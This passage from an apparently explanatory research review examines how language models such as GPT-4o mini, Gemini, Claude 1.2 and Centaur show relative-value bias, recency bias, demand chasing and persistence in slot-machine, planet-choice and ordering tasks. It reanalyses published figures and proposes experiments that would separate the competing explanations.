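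The researchers also examined Gemma's internal activity just before it named a machine. The model's final layer has 3,072 units, each of which produces a number. They tested whether each unit's number varied with the difference between the two machines in absolute value, relative value, or both. In a choice between the $18 winner and the $27 loser, for example, the absolute difference is (18 − 27) / 21 = −0.43 and the relative difference is 1 − 0 = 1. Because they ran thousands of tests, they counted a result only if chance alone would produce it less than about 1 time in 6 million.

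The wording of the history changed Gemma's internal activity as well as its choices. With the plain history, 587 units tracked absolute value and 117 tracked relative value. With the comparisons, 59 units tracked absolute value and 2,199 tracked relative value.

This doesn't show how the bias arises. The final layer comes just before the answer, so its activity may partly reflect a choice already determined in earlier layers. Hayes and colleagues also did not alter the activity to see whether Gemma's choices would change, which would have tested cause more directly.

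### Evidence from newer models

All of these results come from models released in 2023 and early 2024. Nobody appears to have published a replication of either study with a model from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether current models have the same bias. Asking for expected payoffs reduced the bias, which suggests that a model that works out averages before answering would show less of it. But GPT-4's result in the two-pair dollar task suggests that greater ability alone may not prevent the bias when a model has to answer immediately.

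Two newer studies examine related questions, but neither tested whether models carry a preference from one set of options into another. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that context shifts language models' choices between products, and that the frontier models in its sample were the most sensitive to context. One explanation it considers is that models infer the user's preferences from the context, which has little to do with how a slot machine's payouts compared with those of the machine it was paired with. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models' risky choices when the prompt stated the odds with their choices when they had to rely on past outcomes.

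A replication would be inexpensive because the original game takes 48 short answers per run, so 30 runs with one model and one prompt require only 1,440 calls. Comparing the plain history with the one-payoff-per-line version would show whether a newer model's choices still depend on which payoffs appear together.

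## Experiments in which language models follow the latest outcome

Testing for recency bias requires payoffs that vary much more from round to round than those in Hayes and colleagues' dollar task. In March 2025, Horowitz and Plonsky used four tasks with such payoffs to test GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024. In each task, 40 agents per model played with the full history restated in every prompt and another 40 played in a running conversation, for a total of 640 games of 100 rounds. The 110 human participants each played one task, and the more points they earned, the more likely they were to win a £0.50 bonus. All players had complete feedback, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

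The table shows how often each group chose the second option:

| Task | First option | Second option | Gemini, history restated | Gemini, conversation | GPT, history restated | GPT, conversation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | always 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%), average −0.1 | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| Rare win | always 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%), average 0.1 | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% | 28% |
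| Matched | 6 or 0, average 3 | 8 or 0 in the same rounds, average 4 | 96% | 67% | 77% | 59% | 91% |
| Opposed | 6 or 0, average 3 | 9 or 0 in the opposite rounds, average 4.5 | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% | 65% |

### Similar averages, different sequences

Every group usually took the risky option when its rare outcome was a loss, and avoided it more than half the time when its rare outcome was a win. People and models therefore both behaved as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. Both also found the better option more easily when it never paid less than the other (the matched task) than when it paid less half the time (the opposed task).

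We can learn little from these averages about how the players chose. A player who follows the last-outcome rule takes the second option in 90% of rounds in the rare-loss task, 10% in the rare-win task, 75% in the matched task (guessing when both options pay 0) and 50% in the opposed task. The results for both people and the models resemble this pattern, although people chose in a different way.

After a rare payoff, the models reacted strongly in the next round and hardly at all in the round after that. People's reaction, by contrast, was weakest three rounds after the payoff and then grew, the same wave pattern that earlier experiments had found.

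People also tended to switch after a surprise, even a pleasant one. In the rare-win task, they left the risky option 67% of the time when it had just paid them 10, compared with 48% when it had just cost them 1. In the rare-loss task, people who had taken the sure 0 moved to the risky option 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it gain 1. None of the models showed this pattern, and they tended instead to move towards whichever option had just paid well.

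A player who uses only the last round cannot improve with practice, and in most cases the models' choices did not improve over the 100 rounds. Gemini with the restated history was the main exception and improved steadily in the matched and opposed tasks. People improved in the same two tasks, mostly early on.

In the opposed task, the last-outcome rule earns 3.75 points per round on average, the same as tossing a coin, because the rounds are independent. Always choosing the second option would earn 4.5. By the end of 100 rounds, a plain average of the payoffs would favour that option in about 97% of games. In conversation, both models chose the second option about half the time.

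### What the agreement scores can show

Horowitz and Plonsky compare models and people by how often their choices agreed with the last-outcome rule. Averaged over the four tasks, agreement was between 78% and 91% for the models and 67% for people. A player who ignores every payoff can also agree with the rule often, so the second column of the next table gives the agreement rate for a player who always takes the sure 0 in the rare-win task and the second option in the other three. The rate for the matched task is based on the assumption that half of the ties count as agreement.

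| Task | Player who never changes | Gemini, history restated | Gemini, conversation | GPT, history restated | GPT, conversation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | 90% | 81% | 94% | 98% | 91% | 67% |
| Rare win | 90% | 93% | 96% | 76% | 56% | 69% |
| Matched | 75% | 75% | 76% | 66% | 63% | 73% |
| Opposed | 50% | 88% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 58% |
| Average | 76% | 84% | 91% | 82% | 78% | 67% |

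The player who never changes averages 76%, well above people and almost level with GPT-4o mini in conversation. This player scores low only on the opposed task, so that task provides the best evidence of the four. All the models agreed with the rule in at least 87% of rounds on that task.

The scores from the two tasks with rare payoffs become more useful when combined with the choice rates. In the rare-loss task, let r be the share of risky choices after a gain and q the share after a loss. Then

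choice rate = 0.9r + 0.1q

agreement = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − q)

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

agreement − choice rate = 0.1 − 0.2q

For GPT-4o mini with the restated history, the left side is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08, so q is 0.10. The model took the risky option after only about 10% of losses, whereas a player who never switched would have taken it after every loss. The same method works for the other models and for the rare-win and opposed tasks. For people, Horowitz and Plonsky directly report the choices after each payoff, separated by the person's previous choice. The last column below averages those figures.

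| How often players took the second option | Gemini, history restated | Gemini, conversation | GPT, history restated | GPT, conversation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss, after it gained 1 | 81% | 94% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| Rare loss, after it lost 10 | 15% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 64% |
| Rare win, after it lost 1 | 7% | 4% | 26% | 46% | 25% |
| Rare win, after it gained 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 75% | 32% |
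| Opposed, after it paid 9 | 99% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 72% |
| Opposed, after it paid 0 | 23% | 0% | 16% | 1% | 58% |

Rounding in the published percentages could shift the models' figures by about five points after a rare payoff and about one point elsewhere. That is too little to explain the difference between the models and people, since a single loss of 10 lowered the models' rate of risky choices by 66 to 89 points and people's by 5. The main conclusion therefore holds, although the agreement scores alone are poor evidence for it.

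If the models had used a running average with a learning rate of 0.5, they would have avoided the risky option for about three rounds after a loss. Their reaction almost disappeared after one round, so their effective learning rate must have been much closer to 1.

### Two ways of following the last round

The opposed task cannot distinguish the last-outcome rule from win-stay, lose-shift, and the rare-loss task almost never can. In the rare-loss task, the two rules predict different choices only when the player has just taken the sure 0 and the risky option has lost 10.

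The rare-win task distinguishes well between the last-outcome rule and win-stay, lose-shift. A player who follows win-stay, lose-shift always switches away from the sure 0, because 0 is not a gain, and switches away from the risky option whenever it loses 1. Gemini's choices matched this rule in 27% to 28% of rounds and the last-outcome rule in 93% to 96%. In conversation, GPT-4o mini's choices matched win-stay, lose-shift 92% of the time and the last-outcome rule 56% of the time.

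A perfect win-stay, lose-shift player would take the risky option in 53% of rounds and would agree with the last-outcome rule 57% of the time by accident. In conversation, GPT-4o mini took the risky option in 49% of rounds and agreed with the rule 56% of the time. A player that alternated between the options would produce similar numbers in this task, but would match win-stay, lose-shift only half the time in the opposed task, where GPT-4o mini matched it every time.

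So GPT-4o mini in conversation probably judged its own latest payoff without comparing it with the other option's. Its choices also agreed more with win-stay, lose-shift (88% on average over the four tasks) than with the last-outcome rule (78%). Both rules ignore everything before the last round, so this difference doesn't count against recency bias, but it does mean the lowest of the headline scores measures agreement with the wrong rule. With the history restated, the same model's choices agreed more with the last-outcome rule in the rare-win task (76% against 44%), so the kind of recency bias depended on how the program presented the history.

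When the history was restated in the matched task, Gemini's choices fit neither the last-outcome rule nor win-stay, lose-shift. Gemini took the better option in 96% of rounds, although both options paid 0 in half of all rounds. After such a round, an agent following the last-outcome rule would have no preference, and one following win-stay, lose-shift would switch. Gemini must have used older payoffs or repeated its earlier choices.

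### Orders that follow the latest demand

Following the latest outcome is a clearer mistake when the player already knows the probabilities. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, a small open model from Meta, a stock-ordering problem. The player orders goods before knowing the demand, and unsold goods are worthless. Each game had 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every condition ten times with different demand sequences.

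Each unit sold for 12 francs and cost 3 or 9. In the version that matches earlier work on people, every demand from 1 to 300 was equally likely, and the prompt included this information. The best order is the quantity at which the chance of selling out equals the cost divided by the price. At a cost of 3, this chance is 25% and the best order is 225. At a cost of 9, it is 75% and the best order is 75. The latest demand doesn't help predict the next one, so there is no reason to move the order towards it.

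The models very often moved their orders toward the previous round's demand. To measure this, the researchers sorted rounds by how far the previous order had missed that demand, then counted how often the next order moved toward it. Each player faced both costs, some in one sequence and some in the other. The next table shows the results for the quarter of rounds with the smallest misses and the quarter with the largest.

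| Share of orders that moved towards the last demand | Cost 9 first, smallest misses | Cost 9 first, largest misses | Cost 3 first, smallest misses | Cost 3 first, largest misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72% | 86% | 71% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 100% | 11% | 83% |
| LLaMA-8B | 38% | 69% | 42% | 75% |
| People | 23% | 17% | 25% | 38% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate a human bias called demand chasing. The figures for people come from an experiment that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000, and they are low mainly because people usually did not change their orders. After the largest misses, people kept the same order 72% of the time when the cost of 9 came first and 59% when the cost of 3 came first. When they did change it, they moved towards the last demand 58% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second, compared with 92% and 93% for GPT-4. So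 when the cost of 3 came first, people who changed their orders chased demand about as often as GPT-4 did.

Random variation in the models' orders explains only a small part of the result. If orders varied randomly around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 20 units, they would move towards the last demand about 55% of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly did so much more often, so they were probably chasing demand, though GPT-4o moved away from demand after small misses in one condition.

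The experiment is less clearly evidence of a recency bias. The prompt gave the last order, the last demand, the last profit and a running total of profit, but no earlier demands, so the experiment could not test whether models give recent demands more weight than older ones. It shows only that models respond to a number they should ignore.

Other ordering experiments had the opposite result. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave a similar problem over 20 rounds to five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose agents had a memory of past observations and orders. The researchers measured chasing by the correlation between each order and the previous demand, and found much less of it in the models than in people.

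The two measures can give different results for the same orders. An agent that moves its order one unit towards the latest demand every round scores 100% on Liu and colleagues' measure, but over a long game the correlation between its orders and the previous demand is only about 0.1, because each order depends mostly on the demands before that one. The difference in memory may also matter, but neither study isolates its effect.

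*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) also reports that models' orders stayed close to the best quantity while people's varied from round to round. In a forecasting task from *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), where past demand does help predict the next day's demand, all the models reacted less than people did. Demand chasing therefore looks more like a result of particular prompts and measures than a general habit of language models.

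### Tests of newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Horowitz and Plonsky's four tasks with newer models. The closest evidence comes from tasks in which the better option changes, and most of it is inconsistent with choosing based only on the last round.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave such a task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2. The models almost always repeated a choice after a win but were much less likely to switch after a loss, so they followed only the win-stay half of the win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

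*CogJev* (2026) compares small models' choices right after a reversal with their choices once they have had time to adjust. Intern chose the new best option in 42% of the first five rounds and 91% of rounds 15 to 19, and Jev went from 37% to 85%. A player who followed the last outcome would reach its final level almost immediately, so these two models must have needed several outcomes to switch. Four others still chose the new best option only 43% to 55% of the time in the later rounds, and Minitaur picked the same option on all 800 trials.

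*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models found the good decks in a card-gambling task earlier than people and chose more consistently. According to the fitted formula, most models also reacted more strongly to outcomes than people did, especially to losses. But the fitted value for this reaction describes how much the size of a payoff matters, and a model can react strongly to payoffs without favouring recent ones.

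An older result agrees better with Horowitz and Plonsky, who suggested testing players on sequences with a real pattern, such as regular alternation, and predicted that people would notice the pattern but language models would not. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) had already reported an example in which GPT-4o missed a regular pattern of reversals because it kept using win-stay, lose-shift. One example from a 2024 model is weak evidence, and the prediction remains largely untested for current models.

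Ge and colleagues showed models lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each of two options and asked for a single choice. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. This would be very unlikely if their choices depended only on the end of each list. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that option much less often. The study did not vary the order of the payoffs, so recency is only one of several possible explanations for their choices.

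*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the most current test, covers 11 models available in October 2026. It used 256 invented work settings, each with a routine job and two tools that could do it. A log gave each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The model then learned that the better tool had just failed and chose a tool for the next run. One more failure hardly changes such a record, so the better tool was still the right choice.

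With an irrelevant note in memory, the models switched to the worse tool only 0.4% of the time. Nearly all of those switches came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which did so in 4.3% of cases. A recent failure by itself therefore had almost no effect on current models. But the task was easier than Horowitz and Plonsky's because the log already contained the counts and the tools differed so much. A model could pass this test and still follow the last round when it has to work from a raw list of payoffs.

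Models switched to the worse tool much more often after the latest failure when they had written themselves a lesson about it. The model first read an account of the failed run and wrote advice for the future, and a new session of the same model then read that advice alongside the full log. The switching rate rose to 11.6% overall, reaching 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max and 27.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched.

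The lesson added no information about the tools, since the log and the report of the failure were already in the prompt. It also had little effect by itself. When the prompt included the same lesson and a report that the last run had succeeded, the model chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki did not test a note that only repeated the report of the failure, so the lesson's effect after a failure could come from either its advice or the repetition.

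Not all of these switches were mistakes. When a tool has just failed, it is reasonable to suspect that it is still broken unless failures are known to be independent. The lesson raised the rate by about 4 percentage points in the half of the settings where the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and by about 18 points in the other half.

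## Experiments in which language models ignore recent losses

The models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested usually switched options right after a loss. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 instead chose the same option again after almost every loss. In each game, the model chose between planets X and Y for 100 rounds. Each visit yielded either 100 gold coins or nothing, which counts as a loss here. The prompt listed all earlier visits and their results, but not what the other planet would have yielded, and the model answered with one letter.

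The researchers combined two versions of the task with four sampling settings and ran 200 games per model for each combination, or 4,800 games in all. In one version, both planets paid 25% of the time. The table shows the results for this version at a sampling temperature of 0:

| | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched after a loss | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Games with at least 80% of choices on one planet | 97% | 95% | 90% |

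At a temperature of 0, a loss could lower the probability a model gives to its choice without changing its answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would reveal such a drop, but it made little difference. After the opening rounds, the models still repeated their choice after 96% to 99% of losses. Switching became noticeably more common only at a temperature of 2, where DeepSeek switched after about 15% of losses.

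Staying on one planet did not reduce the models' rewards in this version, because any way of dividing visits between two equal planets earns about 25 rewards. An unbiased learner may stick to one planet, although Wang and colleagues expect it to split its choices evenly. For example, if X has given a reward once and Y never has, the average for X can fall with each loss but never reaches zero, so a learner that always chooses the planet with the higher average stays on X permanently.

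In the other version, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, so staying on X after a loss was correct. At a temperature of 0, Gemini switched after 1% of losses, DeepSeek after 2% and GPT-4.1 after 10%. Gemini earned 74.2 rewards per game and GPT-4.1 earned 73.2, while a player who always visits X would expect 75. But the models' tendency to start with X helped them, and staying with the first planet that gave a reward could have lost them many rewards if Y had been better.

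On average, people divided their choices almost evenly, 49% to 51%. DeepSeek's average was also even in one setting, but only because it got stuck on planet X in some games and planet Y in others. The standard deviation of the share of choices for one planet is more informative than the average. It was 18 percentage points among people and 45 among DeepSeek's games. It would be 50 points if DeepSeek chose only X in half its games and only Y in the other half, and 5 if every choice were a coin toss. If people's shares followed a bell curve, about one person in ten would have chosen the same planet at least 80% of the time.

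This comparison is only rough. Wang and colleagues cite Dan and Loewenstein (2019), *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, for the human figures. Dan and Loewenstein assigned exactly 25 rewards to each option before a game began and looked for arrangements that would steer people towards one option, whereas the language models received independent random rewards.

### Slow learning or repetition

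Wang and colleagues fitted the delta and softmax rules to the models' choices. With equal planets, the average learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22, and the inverse temperatures were almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They conclude that the models learn slowly and nearly always choose the option they value more.

The fitted formula cannot produce such rare switching, however, if it counts a reward as 1 and a loss as 0, as the reported totals of about 25 suggest. The estimate for a planet that pays 25% of the time stays near 0.25. If the other planet has never paid, its estimate is 0, the starting value in the fits. The chance of staying is then

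1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)) = 78%

The formula therefore predicts switching in 22% of rounds, and slightly more often right after a loss, when the estimate for the chosen planet is lower. If the other planet has also given rewards, the gap between the estimates is usually smaller and the predicted switch rate is higher. Switch rates of 3% to 9% would require a gap of 0.46 to 0.70, or an inverse temperature of about 9 to 14 at a gap of 0.25.

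The formula is therefore missing something, probably persistence. Wang and colleagues suggest adding it, although they first describe the high inverse temperatures as genuine.

Persistence could also explain the low learning rates. If a language model just repeated its last choice, a high learning rate would push the estimated value of that option close to zero after each loss and predict many switches that never happen. A low rate would fit better because it avoids those false predictions, even though the language model was not learning from payoffs at all.

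### Learning more from wins than from losses

Learning more from better-than-expected payoffs than from worse-than-expected ones could also make switching rare. Schubert and colleagues had Claude 1.2 play in four imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines, for 24 visits per casino. Claude saw only the payoffs of the machines it chose. Over 50 runs, the fitted learning rate averaged 0.86 for payoffs above the current estimate and 0.08 for payoffs below it. People showed a similar but weaker difference in an earlier experiment.

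A learner with these rates gives great weight to the latest win and very little to the latest loss. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, one win raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.93, but one loss lowers it only to 0.46. It takes about eight losses in a row to halve the estimate.

It also overrates whatever it keeps choosing. If p is the chance of a win, the estimate settles around the value at which wins and losses balance:

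0.86p / (0.86p + 0.08(1 − p))

This gives an estimated value of 0.78 for an option that gives a reward 25% of the time and 0.97 for one that gives a reward 75% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' task with equal planets, an estimate around 0.78 would make switching rare. If the other planet has never given a reward and the inverse temperature is 5, the softmax rule predicts switching after roughly 4% of losses, close to the observed rates. Unequal learning could therefore explain the result without any persistence.

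But Schubert and colleagues did not include persistence in their formula, and Sugawara and Katahira showed that this omission can make equal learning look unequal. Two further experiments with Claude do not settle the matter. In the first, Claude also saw what the other machine would have paid, and it learned more from that machine's bad payoffs than from its good ones, the reverse of the pattern for the machine it chose. In the second, half of the visits in some casinos belonged to "someone else". The fitted learning rates for Claude's own choices were 0.36 for good news and 0.08 for bad, while a single rate was enough for the other player's choices.

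Both results suggest that Claude favoured its own choices. It may have interpreted the payoffs as supporting those choices, or just repeated them. A formula without a persistence term cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Schubert and colleagues also found unequal rates in seven other models, including GPT-4, so the pattern is not limited to Claude 1.2. Among four versions of Llama 2, the inequality was larger in those trained for conversation, and smaller in the 70B models than in the 7B ones.

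### Copying frequent actions

Some models repeat whichever action appears most often in their history, even if it brings low rewards. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, tested this by having Google's Gemma 2 models choose among ten coloured buttons. They gave the models invented histories that began with random presses and then repeated the last press up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the highest reward among those in the history.

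In these histories, the most frequent button was usually also the last one pressed. The small model may therefore have copied the latest action regardless of how often each action appeared. Ending some histories with a single press of a different button would help show whether the model follows the latest action or the most frequent one.

Schmied and colleagues further trained the small model on similar games using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In histories with up to ten repetitions, this training reduced the model's share of choices for the most frequent button from 70% to 35%. The share remained high after many repetitions.

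Simple copying is less likely in the models that Wang and colleagues tested if other models improve with size as Gemma 2 did. Their behaviour more closely resembles that of the 27B Gemma 2 model, which favoured the best option it had tried. In games with ten buttons, the 27B model pressed only about 65% of them in 50 rounds, even when it could reason in writing.

Under partial feedback, a model that overreacted to early losses on one option can also look persistent, because it keeps choosing another. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on repeated-choice tasks. The trained models earned higher average rewards but were more likely to stop exploring early, and some gave up on an option after a few poor payoffs.

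The Qwen models received only the number of plays and the average payoff for each option, so early commitment does not require a list of past choices. But the number of plays still shows which option a model has chosen most, so the models may have been copying their most frequent choice.

### Centaur and the difference between predicting and playing

Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur would adapt when the better option changed. One option paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after round 50. The researchers ran 32 games in which Centaur saw its own earlier choices and their results.

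Centaur's preference for the first option weakened only slightly after the swap. It never switched in some games, and in others it chose the first option about 40% to 60% of the time, which looks more like guessing than persistence. The ordinary Llama 3.1 70B reversed its preference more clearly. Namazova and colleagues compared both models with a simulated learner that had a learning rate of 0.5, so this test does not measure how much Centaur's choices differed from people's.

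Centaur nevertheless predicted the simulated learner's next choice better than Llama did. Prediction is easier than playing because the prompt contains the learner's actual choices. A rule that mostly repeats the last choice can predict well but fail to adapt when it plays, as in Wilson and Collins's simulation.

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, shows how far prediction can succeed without using rewards properly. In one test, simulated players chose among four options with drifting payoffs. They followed their reward estimates, apart from a 10% share of random choices. Xie trained several models to predict their choices, including a version of Llama 3.1 70B. With the rewards in the record, this model gave the players' actual choices an average probability of 68%. A version trained without the rewards still reached 62%, compared with 25% for guessing.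 (These are geometric averages.)

Xie then replaced each player's past rewards with those of another player but left the choices unchanged. Under the rule that had generated the choices, the average probability of the actual choice fell from 70% to 9%. Under the Llama model trained with rewards, it fell only from 68% to 56%. The model had learned to rely largely on past choices, even though rewards had driven nearly all of them. Centaur may have learned something similar from human choices, although Xie did not test this.

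The way an experimenter turns a model's probabilities into choices can also hide learning. Minitaur, a smaller model tuned on human choices, never changed its choice in the previous section. Hou (2026) reports in *S1CogBench* that the probability Minitaur gave that choice still varied between 56% and 93%. The benchmark always took the more probable option, so this variation never affected Minitaur's choices. If the benchmark had sampled options according to these probabilities, Minitaur would have chosen the other option up to 44% of the time.

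Hou also gave Minitaur a card-sorting game in which the correct rule changes without notice. Minitaur repeated a wrong rule on 22% of trials and abandoned a correct one on 15%, compared with 7% and 2% for people. Random choices would give 17% for each. A model that fails to learn the rule makes both kinds of error, so poor adaptation to a change does not always mean that the model is persisting with an old rule.

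### Why the results differ from those on recency

Rare switching under partial feedback does not rule out a strong recency bias. A player with the strongest possible recency bias would compare only the latest known payoff from each planet. Suppose this player repeats its last choice when the payoffs are equal, its last visit to Y brought nothing, and it is now on X. If X gives a reward, X looks better, and if X gives nothing, the planets are tied. The player stays in both cases, so it never leaves X.

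The next table compares this player with three others. Each has just visited X and found no reward. X has given a reward before, and with partial feedback, Y never has.

| Rule | Partial feedback | Complete feedback, and Y has just paid |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the higher average so far | Stays | Stays unless Y's average is now higher |
| Compare latest known payoffs, repeat if tied | Stays | Switches |
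| Repeat the last choice | Stays | Stays |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Switches | Switches |

Wang and colleagues' results are thus strong evidence only against win-stay, lose-shift. The type of feedback could explain much of the contrast with Horowitz and Plonsky, whose models could see when the other option would have given a higher payoff on the last choice, but it cannot explain all of it. GPT-4o mini in conversation mostly followed win-stay, lose-shift, so it should also have switched often under partial feedback. Claude 1.2, by contrast, favoured its own choices even under complete feedback.

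Both studies showed the models their past choices, so this is a weaker explanation. Horowitz and Plonsky's restated history listed the choice in each round along with both payoffs. The wording may still matter, because Wang and colleagues' prompt ended partway through an answer, after the word "Planet", which may have encouraged the models to continue a repeated pattern. Neither study tested this.

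The frequency of rewards could affect switching, because a loss is little reason to leave an option that usually gives no reward. Yet the models switched about equally rarely whether X gave a reward 25% or 75% of the time. This comparison is not decisive either, because raising the rate to 75% also made X better than Y.

The remaining difference is that Wang and colleagues used newer models than Horowitz and Plonsky. But there is no steady trend across model generations from reacting to losses towards ignoring them. Claude 1.2, which is older than all of these models, also learned little from losses. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2, which are newer, rarely switched after losses in the reversal task described in the previous section.

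Feedback is therefore the best-supported of the four explanations, but the studies differ in too many ways to measure its effect.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A crossed experiment would test every combination of the four factors. The experimenter would write the histories, as Schmied and colleagues did, so that every model saw the same evidence. Each history would show the payoff of either one planet or both in each round, and both planets would pay out at the same rate, either 25% or 75% of the time. The models would include current ones and any from the two original studies that are still available.

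Past choices are harder to vary, because under partial feedback each payoff reveals which planet the player visited. One solution is to use the "someone else" wording from Schubert and colleagues, so that half of the prompts would say the model had made the visits and half would say another player had, with the same planets and payoffs in both. Each planet should appear equally often, so that a model could not just copy the more frequent name.

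Each history would come in two copies that differed only in whether the last visit earned a reward. The difference in how often the model chose that planet again would measure the effect of a recent loss. Testing 200 histories for each of the eight combinations of feedback, reward frequency and wording would require 3,200 one-letter answers per model, enough to estimate each effect to within about ten percentage points.

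If feedback explains the contrast, a recent loss should matter much more when the prompt also shows that the other planet has just given a reward. If the record of a model's own choices explains it, the loss should matter more when someone else made the visits. If reward frequency has an effect, results should differ between the 25% and 75% histories. If model generation has an effect, results should differ between models given identical prompts.

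The experiment should also include complete games, because written histories cannot show how a model's early choices limit what it learns later. Sugawara and Katahira's design for people would suit this purpose, as it used both types of feedback and three kinds of pairs: two options that each paid 50% of the time, a 25% option with a 75% option, and a 17% option with an 83% option that swapped after 12 rounds. The analysis should allow for unequal learning and for persistence over several past choices. Researchers should also check that games simulated from the fitted formula have the same switch rate after losses as the model's own games.

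## What reasoning before the choice changes, and why the biases arise

Most of the language models that favoured recent payoffs, relative value or their own earlier choices had to answer immediately. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested what changes when a model reasons first. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show it 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player names the button that favours red. Eight models played at two levels of reasoning effort, and 20 others played at one level. In total, the models played over 55,000 games and 46 people played 4,600.

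### Early and late evidence

The red-favouring button stays the same throughout a game, so the age of a colour should not affect its weight. To measure how far players depart from this, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter. A positive value means that late evidence counts more. Compared with the latest colour, one seen k rounds earlier then has a weight of

exp(−memory × k)

A negative value means early evidence counts more, and the weights shrink in the same way from the first colour onwards. At zero, all the evidence has equal weight.

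People had a value of 0.081, a mild recency bias. A colour ten rounds old had 44% of the weight of the latest one, the same decline as under a delta rule with a learning rate of about 0.08. The 0.081 is a single value for all 46 people together, so it doesn't show how much they differed.

The table also shows persistence, defined here as the factor by which the odds of pressing a button rise if it was the last one pressed. The fit limited this factor to 1.05 or higher.

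| Player | Memory, low effort | Memory, extended reasoning | Persistence, low effort | Persistence, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.037 | −0.005 | 4.3 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.101 | −0.019 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.071 | −0.037 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.255 | −0.056 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Grok 3 mini | −0.012 | 0.013 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.224 | −0.020 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
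| gpt-oss-120b | −0.089 | −0.013 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.337 | −0.047 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| People | 0.081 | | 1.06 | |

Extended reasoning moved the memory parameter closer to zero in seven of the eight models, and Grok 3 mini was already there. At low effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a colour from ten rounds earlier only 8% of the weight of the latest one, but with extended reasoning it gave slightly more weight to early colours than to recent ones. Persistence also fell in every model that had room to improve.

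The extreme value for gpt-oss-20b is hard to believe. It implies that the second colour counted a tenth as much as the first and that later ones hardly counted at all. The formula also includes a parameter, similar to an inverse temperature, for how closely the final answer follows the weighted evidence. With the published values of both parameters, the model should name the right button in fewer than 30% of games, but it did so in about 46%. The published values are averages over several fits, which may explain the mismatch. Memory values are generally less reliable for weak models, because answers that barely depend on the evidence give little information about which evidence the model favours.

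Weighting early and recent evidence evenly is not enough to do well. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5's memory parameter was close to zero, which indicates nearly even weighting, but its final answers followed the evidence only loosely. Extended reasoning roughly tripled the measure of how closely its answers followed the evidence, from 0.67 to 2.06, but barely changed the memory parameter.

### Judging evidence and gathering it

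A player can lose points by misjudging the colours it has seen or by pressing buttons that reveal too little, and Guiomar and colleagues measured these losses separately. They measured the first by comparing the player's answers with those of an ideal judge who had seen the same colours. The second is how far that judge's success rate falls below the best possible rate, which averages 68% over all game lengths.

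With extended reasoning, the eight models lost about 3 percentage points through poor judgement, down from about 14, and about 5 through poor button choices, down from about 8. People lost 5.8 points through judgement and 1.5 through their button choices. On average, the models with extended reasoning therefore judged the evidence better than people but were worse at gathering it. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning chose buttons about as well as people.

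More reasoning text does not by itself explain this difference. With extended reasoning, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for each press and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. Choosing the best press also requires no extra calculation, because in this task it is always the available button that seems most likely to be the red-favouring one. So a model that can judge the evidence at the end of the game could use the same judgement before every press. The models did this more often with extended reasoning, but still not consistently.

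Only the final judgement earns points, so the player has no earlier payoffs to react to by repeating a press or switching. The last question also includes an instruction to use all the colours observed, which most prompts in repeated-choice tasks lack. A model could weigh evidence evenly here and still follow the latest payoff when every choice earns points.

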